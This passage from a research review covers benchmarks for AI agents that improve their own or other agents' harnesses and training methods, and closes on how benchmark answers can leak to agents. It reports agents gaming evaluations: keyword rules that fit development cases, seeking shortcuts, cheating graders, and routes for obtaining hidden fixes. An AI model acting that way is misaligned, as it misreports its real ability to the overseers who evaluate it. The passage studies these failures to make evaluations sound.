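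Many benchmarks have "evolution" or "evolving" in their names, but only some test a changing agent. Zhou and colleagues sort them by what changes during the test. In EvoCodeBench, the solution changes as the agent repeatedly refines one program, and the benchmark tracks the program's correctness, speed and memory use. In other benchmarks, the repository changes by growing or moving to a new version. In a third group, the agent itself changes, and the benchmark checks whether what the agent kept from earlier tasks helps with later ones. Success at one of these levels does not imply success at the next.

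*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on changing repositories, using 48 tasks built from the release histories of seven Python projects. The agent must turn one release into the next, and it may edit anything in the repository. It receives the current code, the notes for the next release and the text of any issues or pull requests that the notes link to. It has no internet access and at most 100 steps or model calls. On average, the human-written changes span 21 files, and each task has 874 hidden tests.

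The best of 18 models, GPT-5.4, resolved 12 tasks (25%). GPT-5.2 resolved 22.9%, although it scored 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Newer models would probably do better. Le and colleagues also report a partial-credit score, which is the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass after the patch, or zero if the patch breaks any test that used to pass.

A repository can advance by a whole release without any change to the agent. SWE-EVO tests larger changes than SWE-bench does, but an agent starts the 48th task with the same harness and memory it had for the first. The agent also stays the same across the chained tasks in *Multi-step SWE* and *SlopCodeBench*, where it builds on its own earlier code but does not inherit a changed harness.

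*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests one kind of changing agent, personal assistants that keep memories, skills and files between sessions. The benchmark has 26 scenarios made up of 204 episodes, each in a fresh session. In one type of scenario, a user corrects an old rule, and a later session checks that the agent applies the new rule without falling back on the old one. Every test episode runs twice with the same model, prompt and tools, once with access to what the agent saved earlier in the scenario and once without. The difference between the two scores measures the benefit of what the agent retained.

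In an agent framework called Hermes, all seven models benefited from retained state, gaining 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 0.51 to 0.75. With the model held fixed, retained state raised the score by 0.13 in Hermes but lowered it by 0.08 in another framework, Agent-Zero. Xue and colleagues also checked the records to see whether agents had saved and retrieved the relevant information. Hermes and a framework called nanobot had the same average gain, but the records supported Hermes's gain better.

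*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) put 32 tasks into sequences and tracked agents' success and token use. Two frameworks with fairly similar success rates, between 85% and 96.7%, differed by a factor of up to 31.2 in tokens used on the same task. Token use fell by about 68% when GenericAgent repeated a task, but hardly at all when OpenClaw did, a pattern Jiang and colleagues call "pseudo-evolution". Repeating the same task is a lenient test, however, because an agent that had merely stored the steps of its earlier solution would also use fewer tokens.

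Neither benchmark consists of repository-level tasks, and both mostly concern changes to memory and skills rather than to control code, but they show how to test whether a change is worth keeping. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which also runs agents through linked tasks, updating what an agent retained did not necessarily improve its later performance.

### Improving another agent's harness

*AIE-Bench* (Mishra, Palanimalai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the self-modifying coding agents discussed so far. It gives a meta-agent the harness of a target agent and lets it modify that harness repeatedly. The benchmark fixes the starting version of the harness, limits which parts the meta-agent may change and sets a budget of trials. The target agent then works on terminal or tool-calling tasks, and the benchmark scores the meta-agent by how much the target's performance improves. The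 target can be a different agent or the meta-agent itself.

Because every meta-agent starts from the same target under the same limits, their gains are comparable, unlike those of the published searches.

AgentSWE covers more of the work of building agents. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, a different team from the two Wang teams above, wrote 25 assignments of three kinds:

- In ten creation tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder and builds a complete agent from a written requirement, for example one that translates scientific PDFs.
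- In ten editing tasks, it adds a feature to an existing agent such as Aider or OpenHands without breaking what already works.
- In five optimisation tasks, it receives a working agent and tries to raise its score on a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench or BrowseComp, a test of web research. It may edit only certain files and cannot change the model that the agent runs on.

Each creation or editing task comes with two example cases. The coding agent can submit versions and see how they do on those cases, within limits on time and the number of submissions. The evaluator then freezes the final version and runs it on six cases that the coding agent has never seen. A model grades the results against a list of requirements, and an agent that crashes or produces no usable output gets zero. For optimisation tasks, the evaluator uses the original benchmark's scoring on held-out instances.

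If J₀ is the starting agent's held-out score out of 100 and J₁ is the new one, the optimisation score is the share of the remaining gap that the coding agent closed:

γ = (J₁ − J₀) / (100 − J₀)

Wang and colleagues ran five models in OpenAI's Codex harness. The best averages were 19.1 out of 100 for creation and 31.6 for editing. Optimisation is measured by how much of the gap to 100 the agent closes, so going from 40 to 46 closes 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol closed the most, at only 4.7% on average. Of the 25 optimisation runs, 13 ended above the starting agent, nine below it and three level with it. Only three of the gains and two of the losses were statistically significant.

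The optimisation runs show the same overfitting that sceptics found in harness evolution. The selected versions gained 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones, although both sets came from the same pool. Part of that difference is probably luck, since the procedure keeps whichever version scored highest in development. But the code also shows adaptation to the development cases. On PinchBench, a set of tasks for the OpenClaw agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote rules that matched keywords in a task to prepared instructions for the categories it had seen. The score rose by 59.4 points on the development cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones.

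More surprisingly, many of the agents built from scratch did not work. Wang and colleagues traced 270 tests, each running one delivered agent on one held-out case. In 157 tests the agent failed a basic check, nearly always because it exited with an error or ran out of time. A model that reviewed the code without running it gave agents that scored zero nearly the same marks as agents that scored above zero. The fact that a harness edit looks sensible on reading, as most of those in the earlier searches did, is therefore weak evidence that it works.

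The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because the main comparison built each agent only once. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight tasks three times, GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to extend a tutoring agent scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Two of the five models could easily swap ranks in another run. GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the task materials and graded the creation tasks, which might have favoured its own work, though it ranked only third of five on the creation tasks.

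Other benchmarks also have agents build or improve agents, among them *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which covers several domains.

### Improving how models are trained

In two further benchmarks, the task is to improve the models rather than the harness. This falls outside self-modification with fixed weights, but these benchmarks are the most direct attempts to test whether AI systems could improve the process that produces them. Their protocols would also suit harness experiments.

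*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one of ten research repositories, each containing a different method of training or modifying a model. One fine-tunes a small coding model, another removes weights from a language model, and a third trains an image generator to produce more attractive pictures. The agent has four hours on one B300, a recent Nvidia chip, to improve the method. It may rewrite any of the source code and test its ideas as often as it likes with a quick, approximate measure.

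The evaluator keeps only the source code from the agent's session and discards any model the agent trained, along with its notes and saved files. It then runs the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model. It does the same with the repository's original code on the same hardware. If the new model is better, the cause must be the change to the code or ordinary variation between runs. The agent never sees the final score, although in some tasks its quick measure draws on the same data as the final evaluation.

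To combine ten different measures, Chi and colleagues put them on one scale, where 0 is a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 is the original method and 1 is a perfect result. For a submission that beats the original, with φ the quality of a model,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ_new − φ_original) / (φ_perfect − φ_original)

In the weight-removal task, quality depends on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for which 1 is perfect. The original method gives 53.4. A submission that lowered this to 16.2 closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction and earns a score of 0.37. The gap is measured in the logarithm of perplexity, which is proportional to prediction error and falls from 3.98 to 2.79. Measured in raw perplexity, the same improvement would close 71% of the gap.

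The mean score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent either made the method worse or produced no model. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 only adjusted settings such as training time or model size, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122, which changed how the model learned, averaged 0.226. Chi and colleagues conclude that agents gain most by changing how a model learns but rarely try. This may be partly right, but agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to make such changes, and the extra reasoning could have raised their scores in other ways.

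RSI Bench, which Scale released on 2 December 2026, is broader. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each AI system helps to build a better successor. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to making models run faster. The agent receives instructions, code, data, models, a working baseline and a validation script, and has up to 12 hours on an H100 chip. It submits its method, a recipe for reproducing it and a written summary. The evaluator copies the submission into a clean environment and scores it on a hidden test.

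The score is again the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes. On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that reaches 74% has closed 63 of the remaining 89 points, or 71%. A result below the baseline gets a negative score, down to −100, and an invalid submission gets 0. Before admitting a task, Scale has agents try to cheat the task's grader and fixes any weakness they find.

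With three attempts at each task, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap, the most of 13 models, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model.

| Benchmark | What the agent improves | Budget | Best average share of the gap closed | Attempts below the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSWE, optimisation | The harness of a working agent | Limited time and submissions | 4.7% | 9 of 25 |
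| AI4AI-Bench | A method for training or modifying a model | 4 hours on one B300 | about 17% | 124 of 290 |
| RSI Bench | One part of AI development | Up to 12 H100-hours | 29.7% | – |

RSI Bench has the highest figure partly because it tested newer models. The other two benchmarks both tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, where it closed about 10% of the gap in AI4AI-Bench and 4.7% in AgentSWE. The scales also differ in how much they penalize failure, since a disastrous submission can lose 100 points in RSI Bench but at most 0.1 in AI4AI-Bench.

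### What a low score means

Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 but closed only about 17% of the gap in AI4AI-Bench. Fixing issues and improving AI systems may well be different skills, but these scores do not prove it, because a perfect score may be possible only on Pro V2, where every task has a known solution that passes. In AI4AI-Bench and RSI Bench, the top of the scale is a theoretical limit, such as zero error, which may be unreachable. For instance, no language model can predict unfamiliar text without error, so even an excellent researcher would get a low score on any pre-training task scored against zero loss.

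Yi and Gosai's conclusion that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet" faces the same difficulty. They may be right, but a score of 29.7% cannot establish it, because the scale has no human reference point and an AI system would not have to reach the theoretical limit to speed up AI research. A method that closed 5% of a gap that experts had failed to narrow for years could matter a great deal. Yi and Gosai's observations of how agents fail are more persuasive. The agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts, all of which would hold back a system that had to direct its own improvement.

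One clear advantage of these benchmarks over SWE-bench is that they leave plenty of room to measure progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9% on RSI Bench, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, scored 29.7%.

The order of the models, however, looks similar to their order on issue-fixing benchmarks. In AI4AI-Bench the larger models in each family beat the smaller ones, with Opus 5 ahead of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Terra and Luna. Issue-fixing benchmarks may therefore be a fair guide to which models are better improvers, at least when the differences are large, though they cannot measure how good those models are at improvement. The AgentSWE results fit this pattern less well, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscored both GPT models at creation, but each of those results comes from single builds.

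### One round of improvement

AgentSWE, AI4AI-Bench and RSI Bench all score one session of improvement by an agent that does not itself change. In AI4AI-Bench, Opus 5 may rewrite the training code for a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, but that model never takes over the research. A high score would show that an agent is good at improving other systems, but not that it had become better at improving them or that its gains compound.

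Some notation makes the difference clearer. Let G(A, X) be the average gain in the score of system X after agent A has worked on it with a fixed budget. A one-round benchmark estimates G(A, X) for a single version of A. To show that the improver has improved, researchers would need two versions, A₀ before self-modification and A₁ after it, and evidence that

G(A₁, X) > G(A₀, X)

for the same starting system X. If gains compound, A₂ should do better still.

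Suppose, with invented numbers, that a self-modifying agent's score rises from 40% to 46%, 52% and then 58% over three rounds. An editor whose skill never changed could also have added six points each round, so these scores alone don't show that the improvements compound. If the 58% version could raise a fresh copy of the original agent from 40% to 49% in one round, when the original reached only 46%, that would be evidence of better editing. The test needs a fresh copy because the easiest gains usually come first, so even a much better editor may add fewer points to an agent that is already good.

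Of the four benchmarks in which agents improve AI systems, only AIE-Bench comes close to testing the act of improvement, since it includes a setting in which an agent improves itself over several modifications. But a rising score on terminal tasks wouldn't show whether the later modifications were better than the earlier ones. To find out, researchers would have to have the original agent and the modified one improve the same target, then compare the results.

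The systems that do feed the improved agent back in are searches, not benchmarks. SICA has no separate meta-agent, and Robeyns and colleagues write that its gains would "hopefully" compound because each version makes the next edit. But they measured the outcome with coding tasks and never scored the editing itself. The closest measure is the share of child agents that could still edit code, which was higher in the DGM than with a fixed meta-agent.

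PAST-Bench and SEA-Eval do carry the changed agent forward, but only to the next task. The agent's memory grows, while its rules for what to save and when to look it up stay the same. Xue and colleagues therefore say that PAST-Bench does not test full recursive self-improvement, and they list tests of those rules as future work. They did rewrite the rules by hand, in a version of Hermes with five additions. The benefit of retained state doubled from 0.12 to 0.24 in scenarios with outdated information. The average benefit rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, less than the variation between runs, so even a deliberate improvement to these rules can be hard to detect in an average score.

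RSI Bench could, over time, provide indirect evidence that self-improvement compounds. If AI companies use their models to build the next ones, compounding would show up as each new model outscoring the last by a growing margin. But people also work on those models, with more computing power each year, and the benchmark cannot separate their contribution from the models' own.

AgentSWE already has most of what a direct test would need. One of its editing tasks uses the source code of Codex, and the coding agents that attempted it were running in Codex. GPT-5.5 scored 70 out of 100 on this task, the highest editing score in the main comparison, so it had successfully extended a copy of the kind of program it was running in. The evaluator then tested only the new feature. Comparing GPT-5.5 in the edited Codex with GPT-5.5 in the original on the other 24 tasks would begin to measure whether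 the edit had produced a better improver. The assignment would also have to change from adding a given feature to making Codex better at building agents, because a feature chosen for another purpose might make no difference.

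## Whether repository tasks are harder to optimise for than question answering

Editing a harness brought no gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks but large gains in unfamiliar puzzle games, so the outcome of a search depends on the kind of task. Repository tasks may be especially hard to optimise for. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) argue that a search can try many harnesses when trials are cheap, but expensive and noisy trials require working out from only a few results why a harness fails. Repository tasks are expensive to run, unlike exam questions. If this difference explains the small gains on repository tasks, those gains are weak evidence about how well agents can improve themselves.

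### One question and one bug

A search over harnesses has to get useful information from each failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, an agent might fail by picking B when the answer is C. On a repository-level task, it might fail to fix a bug in a web framework where saved dates lose their time zone and a full repair needs changes to three files.

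The most obvious difference is cost. Answering a question takes one or a few model calls and perhaps a cent. Fixing a repository bug takes a container, dozens of model calls and a test run. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) paid about $180 to run an agent once through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, or about $2 a task. The coding agent that edited the harness cost about $3 for its whole run. Time can be a tighter limit than money, since a terminal task may occupy its container for tens of minutes.

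The price of a trial limits how small a gain the search can detect. If two harnesses each solve about half of their tasks and each attempts n independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.5/n). For a true gain d to be twice that error, n must be about 2/d². A five-point gain therefore needs 800 trials of each harness, which would cost $16 in total for questions at a cent per trial and $3,200 for repository bugs at $2 per trial. Running both harnesses on the same tasks lowers both totals, but the bugs remain far more expensive.

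Mistakes are also harder to find in a long run. A wrong answer to the question comes with perhaps a page of reasoning, while the log of the attempted repair may cover 80 steps. The decisive mistake may be in step 12, where the agent searched only one of two directories and so never found the third file. However, reading logs closely may matter less than this suggests. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues found that broader and larger edits were associated with higher gains, but detailed inspection of logs was not.

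Answering a question and fixing a bug are both graded pass or fail, but fixing a bug takes much more work, so a single grade can hide real progress on a harness. In one VeRO run on Terminal-Bench 2, edits reduced the number of tasks that ended in a crash or timeout from 41 to 27, but the number of tasks solved stayed at 27. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that no single metric can reliably judge a complete repository written in response to an open-ended request, because correctness, fit to the request, reproducibility and code quality all matter. Its method uses a language model to evaluate the repositories and prefers the harness whose output wins more often.

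Results vary between runs on both kinds of task. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), whether the agent is answering a question or fixing a bug. Multiple-choice questions also add luck, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Noise is a bigger problem for bug fixing mainly because repeating the runs, the usual remedy, takes much more time and compute. The environment can also add noise through flaky tests, unavailable services and failed containers. In the Terminal-Bench experiments in *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) retried tasks up to twice when the infrastructure had failed.

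Finally, there are more ways to change a harness that repairs bugs than one that answers questions. An optimiser can improve question answering by rewording the prompt, taking a vote among several answers or letting the model run code. For bug repair, it can change how the agent searches, edits, runs tests, recovers from errors and decides that it has finished, and each change can break something else. But a larger design space also contains more good designs. In VeRO, an optimiser that could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50% to 54%, while one that could edit the whole program reached 61%.

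### What a failing test reveals

Zhou and colleagues take the opposite view and regard coding as an unusually good domain for self-improving agents, because its feedback is specific, traceable and reproducible. If the agent doesn't fix the date bug, the failed test shows which assertion failed, with the expected and actual values. An experimenter can trace that failure to the agent's actions through the repository version, the patch and the log, then restore the same commit in the same container and try a new harness under nearly the same conditions. The science question can also be rerun, but after a wrong answer the only feedback is that the answer was not B.

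Zhou and colleagues also describe a limit to each advantage. A test suite checks only part of a program's behaviour, an agent may take many irrelevant actions before producing a successful patch, and flaky tests or changing dependencies can alter a result. A test can show that the time zone is missing, but not that the agent should have searched a second directory.

The Terminal-Bench runs in VeRO provide evidence for both sides. Of the starting agent's 41 crashes and timeouts, 11 occurred because the model wrote a tool call as plain text where the harness expected structured data. Two of the three optimisation runs found this bug in the logs and removed all 11 crashes. A score on exam questions is unlikely to have led to such a precise repair. However, only three of the 11 tasks then passed in one run, and one in the other. The third run did best, going from 27 solved tasks to 33, by shortening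 the prompts and tool descriptions without fixing the bug.

Even that gain is uncertain. The third run newly solved 12 tasks but failed six that had been solved before, and Ursekar and colleagues ran each configuration only once, using the same 89 tasks for both search and scoring. Specific feedback made one defect easy to find, but it was still hard to predict how much repairing it would help.

### Five domains in the Meta-Agent Challenge

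*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (June 2026) allows a rough comparison across domains. A coding agent acts as the meta-agent and writes a new agent for one kind of task. It can test versions on a development set as often as its time and model quota allow, and the results show which problems each version solved. When time runs out, the evaluator runs only the final version on a separate test set.

To keep the meta-agent away from the answers, it works in its own container. A second container stores the problems and answers, runs the submitted agents, and relays their calls to the permitted model so that it can enforce the quota. Requests to use the test set require a secret key, which is added to the meta-agent's container only after development ends.

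| Domain | Development set | Test set | Time | Model in the new agent | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 60 problems, 2022–2023 | 60 problems, 2024–2025 | 12 hours | Qwen3-8B | Minimal agent, 73.3% |
| GPQA, science questions | 591 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 198 questions from GPQA Diamond | 12 hours | Qwen3-8B | Minimal agent, 59.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 732 problems | 323 problems | 12 hours | Qwen3-8B | Minimal agent, 55.5% |
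| SWE-bench Verified | 250 tasks | 250 tasks, mostly other repositories | 24 hours | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminus-2, 63.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24 hours | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminus-2, 32.6% |

The researchers tested 39 combinations of meta-agent and domain, running each three times. Only five averaged above the human baseline: two on AIME, one on LiveCodeBench and two on Terminal-Bench. None did on GPQA or SWE-bench, so by this count science questions were as hard to optimise for as repository tasks.

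The results look different when measured by the size of the shortfall. The table shows average scores for the four meta-agents that took part in all five domains, with the difference from the baseline in points.

| Meta-agent | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.4% (+1.1) | 57.2% (−2.5) | 55.7% (+0.2) | 44.3% (−19.4) | 26.2% (−6.4) |
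| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3% (+5.0) | 38.3% (−21.4) | 44.6% (−10.9) | 37.3% (−26.4) | 29.6% (−3.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% (−11.6) | 54.1% (−5.6) | 30.0% (−25.5) | 39.3% (−24.4) | 23.2% (−9.4) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% (−51.6) | 29.6% (−30.1) | 26.6% (−28.9) | 29.3% (−34.4) | 18.0% (−14.6) |

Opus 4.6 roughly matched the baseline in the three domains without repositories or terminals, but fell 19 points short of it on SWE-bench. Sonnet 4.6 also had its largest shortfall on SWE-bench. The pattern does not hold for every model, since GPT-5.3-Codex did worst on AIME and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench than on SWE-bench.

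Results on SWE-bench also varied more between runs. The three agents that Opus 4.6 built scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%, so one poor build accounts for much of its shortfall. Six of the nine meta-agents on SWE-bench had a standard deviation above 10 points, compared with seven of the 21 combinations in the other non-terminal domains and none of the nine on Terminal-Bench. The human baselines never varied by more than 5.3 points, so most of this variation must come from differences between the agents built, not from noise in the final test.

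The table's comparison is weaker than it looks, mainly because the baselines differ. On AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, the baseline is a minimal agent with a standard prompt, so a meta-agent could tie by submitting something equally simple. On SWE-bench, the meta-agent had to match a harness that engineers had designed for this sort of work. Opus 4.6 falls only 10 points short of OpenHands, a second human-built harness, which scored 54.4%.

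The new agents also ran on different models, the small Qwen3-8B in three domains and the much stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other two. Meta-agents had twice as much development time on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. On GPQA, they had to tune their agents on questions from another exam, which may help explain why none of them beat the minimal agent.

Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers tested only on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, shows that optimisation can work on long tasks. Its agents averaged 39.3% on Terminal-Bench, against 32.6% for the human baseline, and all three beat the baseline's best run. On SWE-bench they averaged 60.9%, less than three points below Terminus-2 and above OpenHands. The best SWE-bench agent, which scored 65.2%, searched the repository for class and function names from the issue before its first model call, refused to edit test files, and checked its patch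 for syntax errors before submitting.

After adjusting for domain, the number of evaluations a meta-agent ran hardly predicted its final score. Longer intervals between evaluations and a longer total running time were better predictors. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a shortage of trials was not the main obstacle and that careful design mattered more than frequent feedback.

### Noise, lack of room and insensitivity

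A search can end with no gain for three reasons, and a low score alone doesn't show which one applies. Let S₀ be the starting harness's true score, S* the best score any harness could reach with the same model, and σ the standard error when comparing two harnesses.

- With little room left to improve, S₀ is already close to 100%.
- With a score that barely depends on the harness, S* is close to S₀, even if both are far below 100%.
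- With noisy feedback, S* is well above S₀, but σ is too large for the search to recognise the better harnesses.

More trials help only with noise. Nobody knows S* exactly, but a strong existing harness running the same model gives a lower bound.

The main VeRO experiment probably includes examples of all three. Ursekar and colleagues had eight optimisers improve agents running GPT-4.1 mini. Most of the optimisers were coding agents that differed in their tools or models. Each optimiser had three runs on each benchmark, with up to eight evaluations per run.

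| Benchmark | Starting score | Average final score, lowest to highest optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 87% | 86–88% |
| GPQA, science questions | 60% | 58–65% |
| SimpleQA, factual questions with Wikipedia access | 61% | 60–74% |
| TAU-Bench Retail, customer service with tools | 38% | 38–55% |
| GAIA, research questions with several steps | 7% | 7–26% |

Ursekar and colleagues then varied the number of evaluations from 2 to 32. The score stayed between 89.0% and 89.7% on MATH and between 60.0% and 63.0% on GPQA. They conclude that the model itself limits the score on both. MATH scores had little room to improve. GPQA scores could still have risen by about 40 points, so they probably did not depend much on the harness, although a better optimiser might have found an improvement that the ones tested missed.

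On TAU-Bench Retail, by contrast, the score rose from 41.2% with 2 evaluations to 52.8% with 32, as we would expect if good harnesses existed and the search needed more evidence to find them.

The results also show that "question answering" is too broad a category. SimpleQA and GAIA consist of questions, but agents can look things up on both, and their scores improved. Ursekar and colleagues had kept only SimpleQA questions that three larger models failed without tools, so better tools were likely to help.

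Robeyns and colleagues found the same contrast with SICA, which had improved greatly on SWE-bench tasks. In a separate run on AIME and GPQA, it started at an average of 76% and improved little. Having less room to improve was only part of the problem, because OpenAI's o3-mini alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA, better than the whole agent did. In many runs the main agent passed the question to a helper running o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own chain of thought and made its answers worse.

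Kim and colleagues found that some static prediction tasks leave little room for improvement, while others respond little to changes in the harness. On Symptom2Disease, where the model names a disease from a description of symptoms, the starting harness already succeeded so often that little improvement was possible. On USPTO, where the model predicts the ingredients of a chemical reaction, there was plenty of room for improvement, but 68 of the 100 tasks remained unsolved after 64 attempts with the optimised harness.

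Optimising the harness made more difference when the agent could search. One question in HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia passages, is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the right passage in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the passage in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122. The change worked because it gave the model new information, and a repository harness has many opportunities to do that.

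### Terminal tasks under the same rules

HarnessOpt-Bench makes a better-controlled comparison than the Meta-Agent Challenge. It tested 15 optimisers, each a combination of model and coding harness, and gave them the same kind of access to four benchmarks. Each optimiser could run the equivalent of four full passes over the development and validation sets, and the evaluator then scored its final harness on held-out tasks. The table shows gains as a share of the gap between the starting score and 100%, alongside the gain from switching to the best of five existing harnesses.

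| Benchmark | Starting score | Gap closed by the optimisers | Gap closed by the best existing harness | Development and validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA, questions about documents | 34.1% | 21–67% | 60% | 147 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, research in a fixed collection | 46.2% | 9–55% | 44% | 99 |
| GAIA | 0% | 15–45% | 51% | 99 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24.1% | 4–28% | 48% | 53 |

All 15 optimisers had their smallest gain on Terminal-Bench, even though much better harnesses existed for it. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, scored 60.7% with the same model, while the best optimiser reached about 45%. Neither a lack of room for improvement nor low sensitivity to the harness can therefore explain the small gains. On OfficeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, the best optimisers outscored all five existing harnesses.

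This result is the strongest evidence that long, executable tasks are harder to optimise for, but it does not isolate the cause, because Terminal-Bench also had the fewest tasks. Four passes gave an optimiser 212 trials on Terminal-Bench and 588 on OfficeQA, so it had less evidence as well as harder tasks. The models inside the agents also differed between benchmarks. Ursekar and colleagues did not include SWE-bench.

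### Fast gains on SWE-bench

*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, did include SWE-bench, and its results suggest the opposite. In its experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the meta-agent and improved harnesses for three other models. These three models were the same on every benchmark, unlike in the Meta-Agent Challenge.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, 55 tasks | Best round | GAIA, 103 tasks | Best round |
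|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.4% → 87.3% | 3 | 73.8% → 83.5% | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% → 63.6% | 3 | 73.8% → 73.8% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.6% → 41.8% | 2 | 20.3% → 37.4% | 4 |

All three models gained at least as much on SWE-bench as on GAIA, and in fewer rounds. The team attributes this to the SWE-bench failures coming from only one or two parts of the harness, whereas Sonnet's failures on GAIA came from four. Room for improvement also mattered, as Sonnet 4.6 had the highest starting score on SWE-bench and gained the least.

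These gains probably overstate the real improvement. Each score is a pass@2 from the best round, on the same tasks that guided the search. With 55 tasks, each one is worth 1.8 points. GPT-5.4 also fell back to 50.9% by the fifth round, which left only 5.4 points of its 18.2-point gain. But the GAIA scores also used pass@2, repeated tasks and the best round, so these factors do not explain why SWE-bench scores improved faster.

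The evidence therefore does not show that repository tasks are generally harder to optimise for. They are more expensive to learn from, and the Terminal-Bench results suggest that this can prevent a search from finding good harnesses. But their scores often depend more on the harness than exam scores do, because an agent has to find files, edit them and run tests. Flat results on GPQA and SWE-bench probably have different causes.

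### Choosing which tasks to run

If expensive trials are the main problem on repository and terminal tasks, a search could run fewer of them. Miyai and colleagues observe that a task cannot help to choose between harnesses if all of them solve it or none do. By the end of one Terminal-Bench search, 64 of the 89 tasks were at or near one of these extremes. No harness had solved 21 of them, and most attempts at the other 43 had succeeded.

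Their method, Task-CoEvolve, samples a new subset of tasks for each round. If earlier harnesses solved task t in a share p of n attempts, its sampling weight is

w = max(p(1 − p), ℓ) + λ/√n

The first term is largest for tasks that harnesses solve half the time. The term ℓ is a small constant for unsolved tasks, so that the method can still sample them, and zero for all others, while λ sets how strongly the method favours tasks with few attempts. Candidates are tested on different subsets, so the method then estimates each candidate's score on the full set, correcting for each task's probability of being sampled.

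Miyai and colleagues first tried this on three text classification problems, including LawBench and Symptom2Disease. A full search ran 7,800 evaluations over 60 candidate harnesses and reached 48.6% on held-out examples, up from 41.6% for the better starting harness. Task-CoEvolve reached 47.6% with about 7% of the evaluations per round and 49.3% with 20%. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs.

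The 7% result is only weak evidence that the scores were measured precisely. Each candidate was tested on only two or three examples per problem, and in one run the estimated scores had a rank correlation of 0.13 with the true ones. The search still chose a harness that scored 46.4% on the full validation set, compared with 47.8% for the best candidate. Random subsets of the same size also worked, leading to a score of 47.0% on the held-out examples. Many candidates were probably about equally good, so choosing poorly among them did little harm.

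On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Miyai and colleagues searched over ten candidates, using 20% of the tasks in each round. The final score was 61.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 62.9% for a full search, and 41.6% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 42.7%. Both differences amount to one task out of 89. The partial search used 80% fewer input tokens than the full search with Luna and 67% fewer with Qwen. However, both searches drew on the same 89 tasks used for the final scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether either produced a harness that works on new tasks.

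Running time fell by only about half, from 22.2 hours to 11.5 with Luna and from 38.0 to 20.5 with Qwen. Ten tasks ran at once, so the slowest ones largely determined how long a round took, and the meta-agent needed two to three hours to write its candidates no matter how few tasks were used to test them. The most informative tasks were also among the longest. With Luna, trials chosen by Task-CoEvolve used an average of 3.2 million input tokens, compared with 0.7 million for trials chosen at random.

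## Whether answers leak into the evaluation

Every SWE-bench task is a past change to a public project, so its solution was on GitHub before any agent attempted it. An agent that obtains the original fix can pass the hidden tests without diagnosing the fault. A search that runs the same tasks hundreds of times gives its agents many chances to obtain it.

A solution or a hidden test can reach an agent by several routes:

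- The model saw the fix in its training data.
- The issue's own text gives the answer away.
- The agent's copy of the repository includes commits made after the issue.
- The network lets the agent fetch the fixed code.
- Files left over from earlier evaluations contain the expected answers.
- The self-modification loop carries answers forward in its logs, its memory or the harness itself.

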